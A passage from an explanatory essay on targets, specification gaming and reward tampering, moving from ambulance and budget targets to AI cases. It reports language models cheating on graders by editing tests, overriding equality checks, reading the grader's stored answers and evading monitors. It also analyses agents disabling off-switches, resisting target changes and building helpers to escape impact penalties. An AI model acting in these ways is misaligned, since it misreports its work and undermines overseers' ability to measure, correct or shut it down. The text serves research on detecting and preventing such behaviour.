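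The false times explain only part of the reported improvement. The number of trusts that met the target rose from 3 in 2000–01 to 26 of 31 in 2004–05. Bevan and Hamblin report that corrections improved a trust's figure by at most 6%, while reported gains reached 20%. Wales had the same target without star ratings and repeatedly missed it, even after lowering it to 60%. The pressure in England probably produced faster ambulances as well as false records.

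But the 6% covers only altered times. The share of emergency calls that trusts put in category A ranged from under 10% to over 50%. Staff at many trusts alleged that colleagues chose the category to suit the response time, although the inspectors found hard evidence of this only once. Trusts also allegedly moved ambulances from the countryside to towns, where they could reach more calls in time. Years later, services were sending extra vehicles to the same call to make sure they met the limit, and one in four vehicles turned back before arriving, according to Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service*. These methods changed real response times but did not necessarily help patients.

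A target can also encourage those already past it to slacken, which Bevan and Hood call a threshold effect. They suggest that ambulance trusts aimed to meet the 75% target without exceeding it. The figures give this only limited support, since the best result in the country stayed between 86% and 88% throughout.

The ambulance records may also make cliffs look worse than other schemes, because gaming at a cliff is easier to detect. If the government had judged trusts by their average response time, taking a minute off any call would have been equally useful, so false times would have been spread across the whole distribution instead of forming a visible spike. The word-game experiments don't have this problem, because the experimenters compared every claim with the words on the page.

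### Jensen's case for a straight line

To avoid the problems caused by sudden jumps in pay at a target, the economist Michael Jensen argues in *Paying People to Lie* (Jensen, 2003) that companies should keep budgets for planning but stop tying pay to them. He proposes that pay rise in a straight line with performance, with no threshold, jump or cap.

Jensen describes two kinds of damage. When negotiating budgets, managers understate what they can do and their superiors exaggerate it, so the company loses information it needs to coordinate its parts. Managers then distort their results to meet the targets, often by moving sales or expenses from one year to another. In one of his examples, managers at a maker of heavy equipment shipped unfinished machines from England to the Netherlands to record the sales in time for their bonuses. Workers finished the machines in a warehouse near the customer,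 at great expense, and the company's profit fell.

Managers who are certain to miss a target have the opposite incentive. Suppose the target is 100 sales a year, and a manager expects 70 this year and 95 next year. Moving five sales into next year loses nothing now and secures a bonus later. Jensen saw something similar at a manufacturer whose managers had announced a price rise for 2 January, which encouraged customers to order before the end of the year. When the managers realised in November that they would miss their targets anyway, they announced the largest quarterly loss in the company's history. A one-sided target can therefore lead people who are far below it to under-report their results.

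When pay rises in a straight line with sales, a sale earns the same in either year, so moving it gains nothing except earlier payment. But Jensen goes too far when he writes that linear formulas "provide no incentives to lie", because an invented sale still pays. He describes a Korean software unit that reported fictitious sales equal to 70% of its total while its managers were chasing bonuses for sales targets. An ordinary commission would have rewarded those sales too. He also admits that evidence on what target systems cost companies is not extensive, and his estimate that reform could sometimes raise productivity by 50–100% is a belief, not a measurement. The experiment by Cadsby and colleagues supports him on the amount of lying, but students could not move words from one round to another, so it didn't test his argument about timing.

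A squared penalty has no threshold at which the payoff jumps, but it still rewards moving results between periods. Suppose the target is 20 and the true results in two periods are 18 and 22. Recording 20 in both periods cuts the total penalty from 8 to 0, while piece-rate pay stays the same. Jensen cites a supermarket chain whose executives did something similar. In quarters when profits beat the budget, they put the excess into other accounts instead of reporting it. A deviation minimiser that keeps its own records could therefore make a fluctuating process look steady without changing the overall total.

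### When today's result sets tomorrow's target

People also sometimes hold back because a good result this year can lead their superiors to set a harder target next year. This is called the ratchet effect. Bevan and Hood trace it to Soviet planning, where, in the economist Alec Nove's words, "a wise director fulfils the plan 105 per cent, but never 125 per cent".

Suppose a factory can make 125 units in a good year and 110 in an ordinary one, and its director earns a bonus for meeting a plan of 100. If the director delivers 125 in a good year, the next year's plan becomes 125, and an ordinary year will then bring no bonus. Delivering 105 in both years earns the bonus twice. The director doesn't need to falsify anything, and the planners never learn how much the factory can make.

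Bevan and Hood point out that the obvious remedy, giving everybody the same fixed target, brings back another problem. Good results no longer make the target harder, but the best performers can relax. If each target instead follows past performance, they have to keep working but gain by hiding what they can do. Earlier research they cite found clear ratchet effects in NHS cost targets in the 1990s. Linear pay avoids the effect only if the rate stays fixed, because an employer who lowers the piece rate after a productive year gives workers the same reason to hold back.

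A deviation minimiser can also exploit a moving target. Suppose the greenhouse controller's target each night is the previous night's reading, starting from 20 °C. It is 10 °C outside, and each degree of heating carries a penalty of 2 points. Holding 20 °C for five nights incurs 100 points. Letting the greenhouse cool by two degrees a night incurs only 60, and from the sixth night the target is 10 °C, which needs no heating. The controller has followed its formula without tampering with the thermometer, but the grower's greenhouse is no longer warm.

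## Changing the sensor, the stored target or the comparison

An agent that can't bring the measured quantity to its target may still be able to change how its score comes about. The penalty (U − t)² depends on the reading U, the stored target t and the code that compares them. Suppose the greenhouse is at 5 °C and the target is 20 °C, which gives a penalty of 225. A controller that can alter any one of the three parts can bring the penalty to zero without heating anything:

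| Part | Change | New penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Make the thermometer always report 20 °C | (20 − 20)² = 0 |
| Stored target | Replace 20 with 5 | (5 − 5)² = 0 |
| Comparison | Make the code return 0 for any reading | 0 |

Changing the sensor, the stored target or the comparison is tampering. An agent that minimises deviation has one more thing to tamper with than a reward maximiser, which has no stored target. If a greenhouse controller freezes its sensor reading at 20 °C, it can no longer measure how cold the greenhouse is. If it lowers the target to 5 °C, it can still measure the temperature, but it has to change the target again whenever the temperature changes, whereas it needs to rewrite the comparison only once.

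### A deleted reference file

GenProg is a program that repairs other programs by simulated evolution. It produces many variants of the faulty code, runs them, and breeds new variants from those with the best scores. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of researchers' first-hand accounts, describes experiments in which a variant scored better the closer its output came to the correct output. The researchers had stored the correct output in text files.

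After several generations, many variants suddenly had perfect scores, although their code was plainly still broken. One variant had deleted all the target files when it ran. With the files gone, the test function gave every variant a perfect score.

GenProg has no plans or beliefs, so the deletion arose from chance variation. It helped the variant's competitors as much as the variant itself, so the scores favoured neither the variant responsible nor a working repair. This was possible because the test function treated a missing reference file as a perfect match. If it had treated a missing file as a failure, deleting the files would have gained nothing.

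GenProg also gamed tests that had no stored reference. When researchers scored a sorting program on whether its output was in order, GenProg made it return an empty list, which has no elements out of order. This was proxy gaming without tampering, because GenProg left the test intact. Lehman and colleagues picked the most striking stories from 90 submissions, so their collection shows that such gaming can happen but doesn't measure how often.

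### An answer already in memory

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI presented a system in which language models write kernels, small programs that run on a graphics chip. The system searched for the fastest kernel that reproduced the output of a reference program written in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. Its objective therefore combined a target with a quantity to maximise. Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) reported in *The AI CUDA Engineer* a median speed-up of 1.34 times over PyTorch, and of up to 381 times for one operation.

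After outsiders could not confirm the speed-ups, Sakana AI said that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code", which let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases (quoted in Halfacree, 2025, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*). The company had already discarded some early results because the system had reused the output of an earlier PyTorch run.

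Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to the benchmark that supplied the tasks, lists a general form of this exploit. The kernel does nothing, but it passes because the checker reads memory that the evaluation has reused. The stored reference and the comparison both work properly, but the value the checker measures did not come from the kernel, as if a controller had wired the thermometer's display to the stored target.

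Matching the target honestly was easy here, since a kernel that copied PyTorch's method step by step would have passed, but it would not have been fast. A kernel that does nothing takes almost no time, so the incentive to tamper came from speed, the part of the objective that the system maximised. The case is therefore weak evidence about agents that have only a target, but many real tasks combine a target with a reward for speed or low expense.

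The correctness check can also fail because of its tolerance band. In later work, the Sakana team accepted a kernel if its output was within 0.00001 of the reference. If all the correct outputs are smaller than that, a kernel that returns only zeros will pass. This risk seems real. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that some of the benchmark's tasks had outputs so small that rounding errors could dominate them.

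The same paper reports that the team's new system averaged a speed-up of 3.13 times on 200 tasks, but only 1.49 times once the team excluded the tasks with exploitable flaws. Some kernels had passed the benchmark's checks with fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. Other researchers now screen Sakana's published kernels before using them. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) took the fastest supposedly correct kernel for each of 59 problems, reviewed it for gaming and moved on to the next fastest if it failed the review.

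### Models that use the grader's own answer

The clearest examples of tampering by a language model come from METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes several by OpenAI's model o3:

- Asked to write a fast kernel, o3 wrote code that searched the memory of the running program for the correct answer, which the grader had already calculated, and returned it. The code also disabled a step that the timer needed to measure the real running time.
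- In another case, o3 replaced the operation that tests whether two results are equal, so that every comparison succeeded.
- On a set of programming problems, o3 replaced the evaluator with a version that reported success every time.

The last two cases involve tampering with the comparison. In the first case, o3 tampered with the timer but did not change the reference or the comparison. It supplied the right answer without doing the work.

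Unlike GenProg, o3 could apparently recognise when a plan went against what its user wanted. METR asked it ten times whether its plan to return the grader's answer matched the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. Instructions made little difference. On one task, o3 planned to cheat in 80% of runs with the original prompt, in 80% when the prompt included a request not to cheat, and in 95% when the prompt included a request to use methods the designer had probably intended. Each prompt was run 20 times, so the difference between 80% and 95% is too small to mean much.

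### Targets that no honest program can reach

A benchmark can measure tampering more directly if honest work cannot pass it. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) takes existing programming tasks and changes their tests to contradict the written description. The "one-off" version changes one expected answer, for example from 4 to 5. The "conflicting" version keeps the original test and adds another that requires a different answer to the same question. The researchers told the models to follow the description if it disagreed with the tests, so a model could pass only by breaking its instructions.

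The models found ways to alter each part of the deviation:

| Part | What the models did |
|---|---|
| Stored target | Edited the tests, despite an instruction not to |
| Comparison | Returned an object that counts as equal to anything |
| Measured value | Recognised the test and returned the answer it expected, or counted how often the test had called the program and varied the answer |

The tricks in the last row leave the testing equipment intact but produce the required value only where the test checks for it, like running the heater under the thermometer. On conflicting versions of tasks from SWE-bench, a set of bugs in real software projects, OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 used each of four methods in more than 14% of their successful attempts. Anthropic's Claude models and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests.

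GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks, and three Claude models cheated on 48% to 70%. But GPT-5 cheated on only 2.9% of the one-off tasks from LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming puzzles. An honest model fails the one-off tasks on both benchmarks, so cheating gained a pass on both, yet GPT-5's rates differ by a factor of 26. One likely reason is that the models had more opportunity to cheat on SWE-bench, where they worked with several tools on projects with many files. They had no tools on LiveCodeBench.

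The prompt mattered too. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt but only 1% under a strict one, which included instructions to stop and explain if a test was wrong. For o3, the rate fell from over 85% to 33%. METR found that instructions hardly affected o3, but it had only asked the model not to cheat, whereas the strict prompt also gave it something else to do.

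Zhong and colleagues also tried restricting access to the tests. Cheating almost disappeared when they hid the tests, but the models also did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Giving the models read-only access restored that performance and protected the stored target. This worked well for Claude Opus 4.1, which had mostly cheated by editing tests, but it did not stop the methods in the other two rows of the table.

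### Measurements from 2026

By mid-2026, cheating had become common enough to interfere with measurements of what a model can do. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found that the result depended on how it scored the runs in which the model had tried to cheat:

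| Cheating attempts count as | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (METR discards them) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. METR detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. It considers none of the three estimates robust. METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures, but a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. Discarding the attempts left no data for several long tasks, so cheating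 must have affected every usable run of those tasks. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR reports that the review changed none of its conclusions.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview published by MIRI, collects other recent figures. In tests that METR reported for February and March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark. In June the software company Cursor had an AI model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 to fix bugs. The reviewing model judged that 63% of the successful fixes came from looking up a known solution. Like o3's kernel, such a fix may be correct, so the test result is accurate even though it is weak evidence of the model's ability.

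It isn't clear whether more capable models cheat more. Rogero cites one benchmark on which they cheated less and others on which the pattern varied by developer. The effect of task difficulty looks more consistent. In a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman, models that didn't cheat on the standard tasks sometimes cheated on harder versions.

### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau ask whether an ideally rational agent would tamper with its sensors. They imagine an agent with a "delusion box", a device between the world and the agent's senses that the agent can program to show it anything. The agent learns about its surroundings and always chooses the action with the highest expected utility. They consider four such agents, which differ mainly in what they value.

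The reinforcement-learning agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. It programs the box to show a reward of 1 for ever. Let P be the probability it gives to the box existing, and r the average reward it can expect if the box exists but it does not use it. Using the box is then worth more than P. Not using it is worth less than P·r + (1 − P), even if the agent would get the full reward in a world without a box. It will therefore use the box once

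P > 1/(2 − r)

If honest work earns an average of 0.5, the agent will certainly use the box once it is 67% sure that the box exists. If honest work earns 0.9, the figure is 91%.

The goal-seeking agent gets a single payment when its observations show that it has reached a goal, and each step of delay halves the payment. It programs the box to show those observations. If faking them takes m steps and honest success takes n, it will use the box once

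P > 2^(m − n)

For example, if faking the goal takes one step and reaching it takes five, the agent will use the box once P exceeds 1/16. If faking the goal takes as long as reaching it, the condition cannot hold, because P would have to exceed 1.

The prediction-seeking agent values correct predictions, so it makes the box show something easy to predict.

The knowledge-seeking agent values learning about its environment, so it does not keep using the box. It learns nothing about the world from observations it wrote itself, and it cannot learn anything else while the box is showing them.

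Like the reinforcement-learning agent, a deviation minimiser with a set point receives a score at every step. On a scale from 0 to 1, a controller that keeps the greenhouse close to 20 °C would score close to 1, so it would need to be almost certain that the box worked before the argument applied. A controller whose target is far out of reach would need much less certainty. Only a low average score makes the box attractive here, but if an agent is certain that the box works, any shortfall is enough.

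Ring and Orseau then let the environment change the agent's own code. Because the reinforcement-learning agent is guaranteed a reward of 1 as long as its code stays intact, it behaves like an agent whose only aim is to survive. It can still watch for danger, because it needs to fake only the reward and not its other observations. The goal-seeking agent has to fake its observations, so it can't see danger while it uses the box. It might therefore look for a safe place before using the box, or pursue the goal honestly. The 20 °C controller would also lose sight of its surroundings if it faked the reading of its only sensor, the thermometer, but not if it changed the target or the comparison.

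These arguments are informal and concern ideal agents that no computer could run. They also assume that utility depends on what the agent observes. The paperclip maker in *Superintelligence* has a goal about the real number of paperclips, so it would gain nothing by showing itself a picture of a full warehouse.

### Judging the future by today's target

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) examines when tampering helps an agent achieve its objective, and how to design agents that gain nothing from it. It separates tampering with the reward function from tampering with the function's inputs. In the greenhouse, the reward function consists of the stored target and the comparison, and the input is the thermometer reading.

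The designer can remove the agent's incentive to change its reward function by having it evaluate every possible future with its current function. Suppose the greenhouse is at 31 °C and the controller could change its target from 20 °C to 31 °C. The change would reduce the penalty from 121 to 0 under the new target, but under the current target the penalty would still be 121 and might get worse, because the controller would later try to keep the greenhouse at 31 °C.

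However, this gives the controller a reason to stop the grower from changing the target. If the grower wants to lower it to 18 °C, the controller expects to hold the greenhouse at 18 from then on, which carries a penalty of 4 under its present target. A designer can remove that reason by making the controller plan as if its target would never change, so that it neither seeks nor resists a change.

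Neither version protects the thermometer, because a false reading of 20 °C still gets a perfect score against the original target. The paper suggests basing the reward on the agent's estimate of the underlying state, here the air temperature, instead of on the raw reading. If that estimate took into account that the controller had frozen the thermometer's reading, it would still predict cold air, and the tampering would not increase the reward. This remedy works only as well as the estimate, which an agent might still find a way to corrupt.

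These remedies are for agents that plan. They would not have helped with GenProg, which kept whatever scored well on the current test.

### How much tampering can gain

On an ordinary cold night, the 20 °C controller might keep the greenhouse at 20 °C on average, with small fluctuations that give a mean squared error of 0.5. The best possible penalty is 0, so tampering can gain at most 0.5. The other greenhouse's controller, which maximises the reading, can heat the thermometer to 60 °C. If the sensor can display up to 125 °C, tampering can add another 65 to the reading.

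These numbers are not directly comparable, because one is in squared degrees and the other in degrees, and a designer could multiply either score by a thousand without changing what the agent prefers. A fairer comparison uses the risk that each controller would accept. Suppose that tampering gives a perfect score unless the grower notices, which happens with probability p. If the grower notices, the controller spends the night switched off. The greenhouse then stays at 10 °C, which means a penalty of 100 for the controller with the target. It gains by tampering if

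p × 100 < 0.5

so it tampers only if the risk is below 0.5%. For the maximiser, the condition is

(1 − p) × 125 + p × 10 > 60

and it tampers if the risk is below 57%. In both cases, the limit is

(perfect score − honest score) / (perfect score − score when switched off)

This is the share of the possible improvement that honest work cannot deliver. It stays the same if the designer rescales the score.

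The controller with the target has a low limit only because it does its job well. Its limit rises on harder days:

| Situation | Penalty if switched off | Penalty with honest control | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cold night | 100 | 0.5 | 0.5% |
| Gusty night, with fluctuations of 4 °C despite heating | 125 | 16 | 13% |
| Hot afternoon, 35 °C with the vents closed and 31 °C with them open | 225 | 121 | 54% |
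| Cold night with a broken heater | 100 | 100 | 100% |

The gusty night is a strong disturbance. On the hot afternoon, the controller with the target cannot reach it and accepts almost as much risk as the maximiser. With the broken heater, it can do nothing useful, so it has nothing to lose. An agent that plans for the whole season would also prepare on easy days for hard ones. If a season has 95 ordinary nights and 5 hot afternoons, the afternoons account for 93% of the penalty that tampering could remove.

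The maximiser's limit also depends on how high the sensor can read. If the sensor displayed no more than 61 °C, the maximiser would tamper only if the risk were below 2%. A maximiser with an easy task and a capped score is therefore much like a deviation minimiser with a reachable target, because each can get close to a perfect score honestly and has little to gain by tampering.

Tampering can also save effort. If a night's heating carries a penalty of 20 points, a controller that holds the thermometer reading at 20 °C and leaves the heaters off avoids that penalty too, so its gain from tampering rises from 0.5 to 20.5 points. Sakana's system could also save effort this way, because matching the reference without tampering took time.

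Two of METR's task sets allow a rough test of the prediction. On HCAST, a collection of software tasks, scores cannot exceed 1, and many tasks are simply pass or fail. o3 cheated in 0.7% of those runs. On RE-Bench, where METR could look for suspiciously high scores, cheating was more than 43 times as common, or above 30%. This fits the prediction if RE-Bench left more to gain. But METR offers other explanations. The model could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, the tasks may have been harder, and the software around the model was different. METR also used different methods to detect cheating, so it may have missed more on HCAST. None of the benchmarks gave the same model the same task once with a target and once with an open-ended score, which would settle the matter.

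### Tampering that looks like success

Giving an agent a target reduces what it gains by tampering on easy tasks, but also makes the tampering harder to notice. A grower who glances at the display knows that something is wrong when the maximiser has tampered, because it shows 125 °C, but the deviation minimiser's tampering makes it show 20 °C, as it would in a healthy greenhouse.

METR found cheating on RE-Bench by inspecting runs with impossibly high scores. This didn't work on HCAST, where an honest success and a successful cheat both score 1, so METR had to ask another model to read through the runs. When it tried both methods on the same set of RE-Bench runs, each found cheating that the other had missed.

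Using a language model to review an agent's work catches cheating more reliably on some tasks than on others. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of cheating by coding agents, a language model was highly effective at recognising unambiguous cases, and extra hidden tests improved detection little. But the monitors that Zhong and colleagues tested caught 86–89% of cheating on the short LiveCodeBench puzzles and only 42–65% on SWE-bench.

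In the greenhouse model, a better monitor raises p, and the controller with the target stops tampering on easy days at a much lower p than the maximiser does. The better monitor only helps if p stays high. METR warns that penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it also trains the model to cheat in ways that the monitor misses. METR suggests fixing the scoring function instead, which removes the opportunity to cheat.

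A designer can also give the agent an honest alternative to tampering. Suppose the 20 °C controller can call the grower for help at a fixed penalty of 30 points. Honest control has a penalty of only 0.5 on an ordinary night, so the controller doesn't call, but on the hot afternoon the penalty is 121 and calling is better. Tampering is then worthwhile only if its expected penalty is below 30 points, instead of 121, so the highest risk worth taking falls from 54% to 13%.

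Zhong and colleagues tested a similar option by letting models end a task and ask for human help when they found an error in it. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but much less for Claude Opus 4.1. The models did somewhat worse on the original tasks, presumably because they sometimes asked for help with problems they could have solved.

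## Penalties for departing from a baseline

The 20 °C controller's formula measures only temperature, so the controller is not penalised for ruining the rest of the greenhouse. The grower could add a penalty for each kind of damage, but would first have to think of them all. An impact penalty is a more general remedy that combines maximising a reward with minimising deviation. The agent still maximises a reward for its task, but it also loses points when the world as a whole deviates from a baseline, a state the designer chose for comparison.

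Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's score at each step as

r − β · d(s; s′)

Here r is the task reward, s is the state after the agent's action, s′ is the baseline state, d measures how far s deviates from s′, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Two of their examples show why the weight matters. An agent that has to cross a room quickly can walk around a vase and lose only a little time, so a modest penalty is enough to protect the vase. An agent that has to make an omelette must break eggs, so the reward should outweigh the penalty, whereas a strict ban on irreversible changes would prevent it from making the omelette at all.

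### Three baselines

Krakovna and colleagues compare three choices of s′:

- *Starting state:* the world as it was when the agent began.
- *Inaction:* the world as it would be now if the agent had never done anything.
- *Stepwise inaction:* the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing in place of its latest action.

(A baseline can also be a policy instead of a state, as it often is in language-model training.)

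The starting-state baseline penalises the agent for changes it didn't cause, such as plants growing or the grower picking tomatoes. If the controller loses points whenever the greenhouse differs from its condition in January, it gains by stunting the plants and locking the grower out, which is called interference.

The inaction baseline removes that incentive, because the plants would have grown and the grower would have picked the tomatoes anyway. But it creates another. Suppose the controller earns 50 points for bringing a tray of seedlings through a frost that would otherwise have killed them. In the baseline the seedlings are dead, so every night on which they are alive incurs a penalty, say of 1 point. With 30 nights left, the controller has three plans:

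| Plan | Reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Save the seedlings and keep them alive | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Save them, then open the vents the next night and let them freeze | 50 | 1 | 49 |

In one example, an agent is rewarded for saving seedlings and penalised for departing from a baseline in which they die. Its best plan is to save the seedlings, collect the reward and then kill them, which returns the world to the baseline. Undoing the good a task achieved in this way is called offsetting.

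With stepwise inaction, the agent is penalised only once for saving the seedlings. By the next night the baseline contains living seedlings, so if they now survive without help, the agent incurs no penalty for leaving them alone but a new one for freezing them. The second plan scores 49 and the third 48.

### How far is one state from another?

The simplest deviation measure is the difficulty of getting back. Write R(x; y) for the reachability of state y from state x. In a world without chance, it is γⁿ if the shortest route takes n steps, and 0 if there is no route. With γ = 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of 0.90. The unreachability measure is

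d = 1 − R(s; s′)

If γ is 1, the penalty applies only to irreversible changes, and any such change incurs the maximum of 1. An agent that has broken one vase can therefore break a hundred more without increasing its penalty.

Relative reachability instead considers every state x that the agent might want to reach, and averages the losses:

d = average over x of max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Suppose the agent could reach ten states from the baseline. Breaking one vase puts two of them out of reach, and breaking a hundred puts nine out of reach. The penalty is the fraction of states lost, so it is 0.2 in the first case and 0.9 in the second, whereas the unreachability measure gives 1 in both.

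A third measure, attainable utility, uses goals instead of states. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions. For each function, V(s) is the most reward the agent could collect from state s if it pursued that function alone, and d is the average absolute difference between V(s′) and V(s) over all the functions. As usually defined, attainable utility counts both gains and losses in ability, while relative reachability counts only losses, but a designer can define either measure either way.

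### Sushi, a vase and a box

Krakovna and colleagues tested the combinations in gridworlds, small grids on which an agent moves one square at a time. The agents learned by trial and error over 10,000 episodes. A performance score, hidden from the agents, ranged from 0 for the unwanted behaviour to 1 for the wanted behaviour.

| World | Unwanted behaviour | Score with no penalty | Combinations that failed |
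|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Taking a dish off a conveyor belt before a hungry customer can eat it | 0.8 | Starting state with relative reachability or attainable utility |
| Vase | Rescuing a vase from a belt, then putting it back so that it breaks | 0.98 | Inaction with most measures |
| Box | Pushing a box into a corner, where it stays for good | 0 | Unreachability with every baseline |

Stepwise inaction passed all three tests when combined with relative reachability or attainable utility.

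In the vase world, the inaction baseline caused no offsetting when the measure counted only irreversible losses. Taking a vase off a belt is reversible, so the rescue incurred no penalty for the agent to offset. In the sushi world, unreachability did not cause interference even with the starting-state baseline, but only by accident. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* explains that the agent can never return to the starting state there, so the penalty is always at its maximum and works like a small fixed penalty for each move.

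The failures are stronger evidence than the successes. For each penalty in each world, the experimenters tried eight values of β between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one with the best hidden score. A designer in a real setting would have no hidden score to tune by. The failures, however, persisted at every value they tried. But the experiments show only the direction of the incentive, not its strength. Taking the sushi adds no steps to the route, and the vase world has no charge for movement, so even a tiny penalty could cause gaming.

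An agent with no penalty maximises reward alone, and no term in its objective compares the world with a baseline. It therefore has no incentive to take the dish in the sushi world or to break the vase it has just rescued in the vase world. In the sushi world it earns 50 points for reaching its goal by either of two equally long routes, whatever happens to the dish, and its score of 0.8 is consistent with occasionally taking the dish by chance. In the box world, however, it loses a point for every step and the shortest route pushes the box into the corner, so it takes that route.

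A reward maximiser does damage as a side effect of its task, whereas an agent with a badly chosen baseline does damage in order to match that baseline. The maximiser also interferes with people when they threaten its reward, for instance when someone tries to switch it off.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, developed the third measure into a full method. They assume the designer will probably get the reward wrong at first and correct it later. The correction is useless if the agent has already destroyed equipment required for the right goal. Most goals depend on much the same things, so an agent that preserves its ability to pursue many arbitrary goals will probably preserve its ability to pursue the right one, even if nobody has specified that goal.

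Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most discounted reward the agent could still collect under auxiliary reward i after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. Then

penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

agent's reward = R(s, a) − λ · penalty / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R is the task reward and λ is the penalty's weight. Dividing by the sum on the right turns the penalty into a fraction of the total auxiliary reward the agent could have attained by doing nothing. In the paper's gridworlds, reaching the goal earns 1 point and ends the episode. No auxiliary reward is available after that, so the fraction is 1 and the agent nets 1 − λ, which is 0.33 at the default weight of 0.67. If λ is above 1, the net reward is negative and the agent never finishes its task.

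The auxiliary rewards were random numbers, and contained no information about crates or people. The default was 30 of them, but five were enough.

| Agent | Jams a crate in a corner | Bumps into a person | Disables its off-switch | Puts a rescued vase back | Stops a pallet on its way to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Full method (stepwise inaction) | No | No | No | No | No |
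| Starting-state baseline | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inaction baseline | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Only losses count | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Relative reachability (inaction baseline, only losses count) | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The last two columns show the same pattern as before. The agent interferes when it is penalised for departing from the starting state, and offsets when the baseline is inaction. With no penalty it does neither, but it fails all the other tests.

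The off-switch column shows why the method penalises gains in ability. If the agent does nothing, its operators switch it off and it can attain nothing more. Disabling the switch therefore increases what it can attain, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains also leaves the agent less free to make changes that people want.

Even the full method passed the off-switch test only because it looked ahead. If an auxiliary reward gives 1 point for every step the agent stays on, with γ = 0.996, disabling the switch now is worth 250 points. Doing nothing now and disabling it one step later is worth 249, so the formula above gives a penalty of only 1, although an agent that kept doing nothing would be shut down. The full method corrects this by assuming that the agent does nothing for several further steps in both cases, and then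 comparing them. The agents that did this had a perfect model of their world, and a version that learned without a model disabled the switch.

The two papers report different results for the starting-state baseline. Agents trained by Krakovna and colleagues left the off-switch alone, but Turner and colleagues found that their agent did so only when the penalty weight λ was above 1. The weights may explain the difference, because Krakovna and colleagues tried values much larger than 1.

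### When doing nothing is a poor standard

A stepwise inaction baseline is only as good as its definition of doing nothing. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving on a winding road. If it does nothing, the car crashes, so spilling coffee over the seats is no worse than the baseline and incurs no penalty. Following the road would be a better baseline, but a designer would have to define a similar baseline for every task.

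The baseline also removes the incentive to repair mistakes. Suppose the controller opens a vent by mistake, and the plants will freeze by morning unless somebody closes it. A moment later, "doing nothing" means leaving the vent open, so the frozen plants are part of the baseline. The controller gains nothing by closing the vent, and if gains count as deviations, closing it incurs a second penalty. Under the inaction baseline, it would have had a reason to close the vent. Undoing an effect is bad when the effect was the purpose of the task and good when it was an accident, but the formula for d doesn't distinguish the two. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020; Vika is Krakovna's forum name) discusses this conflict.

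### Building a helper

Attainable utility measures what the agent itself could do, which is only a proxy for its effect on the world. Stuart Armstrong constructed a case in which the proxy fails to track that effect. His argument about satisficers turning themselves into maximisers raised a similar problem.

A robot earns 1 point for pressing a blue button at the end of a very long corridor. The corridor contains teleporters, and a robot that reaches one can go anywhere from then on, which represents becoming very powerful. The single auxiliary reward is 1,000 points for standing on a red button that only a teleporting robot can reach, with γ = 0.9. Two moves from a teleporter, the robot could attain 1,000 × 0.9³ = 729, and one move away it could attain 810. Moving one step closer therefore incurs a penalty of 81, far more than the 1 point for the blue button. In this setup, the penalty works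 because the robot zigzags down the corridor, always two moves from the nearest teleporter, and never uses one.

Suppose the robot builds a second robot from materials within reach. It doesn't move closer to a teleporter while building, so it incurs no penalty. The first robot then does nothing forever, which carries a penalty of zero under stepwise inaction. The second robot has the same objective, but its penalty still refers to the first robot's abilities. It walks to a teleporter and presses the blue button.

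The second robot must avoid changing what the first could attain. If the penalty covers only gains, the second robot can take the first apart. If it also covers losses, the second robot can commit itself to carrying the first to the red button on request, after the right delay, though the first never asks.

One reply suggested that having to keep the first robot's prospects exactly level might restrict the second robot a good deal, and that weakening the first robot would itself incur a large penalty unless it was reversible. Armstrong answered that the restriction is mild, and later argued that it need apply only to the first action. Another suggestion was that building a powerful general helper might use up the chance to build helpers for the auxiliary goals, which would reduce the first robot's attainable utility and so incur a penalty. Whether this happens depends on the materials and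 the goals, so a designer could hardly rely on it.

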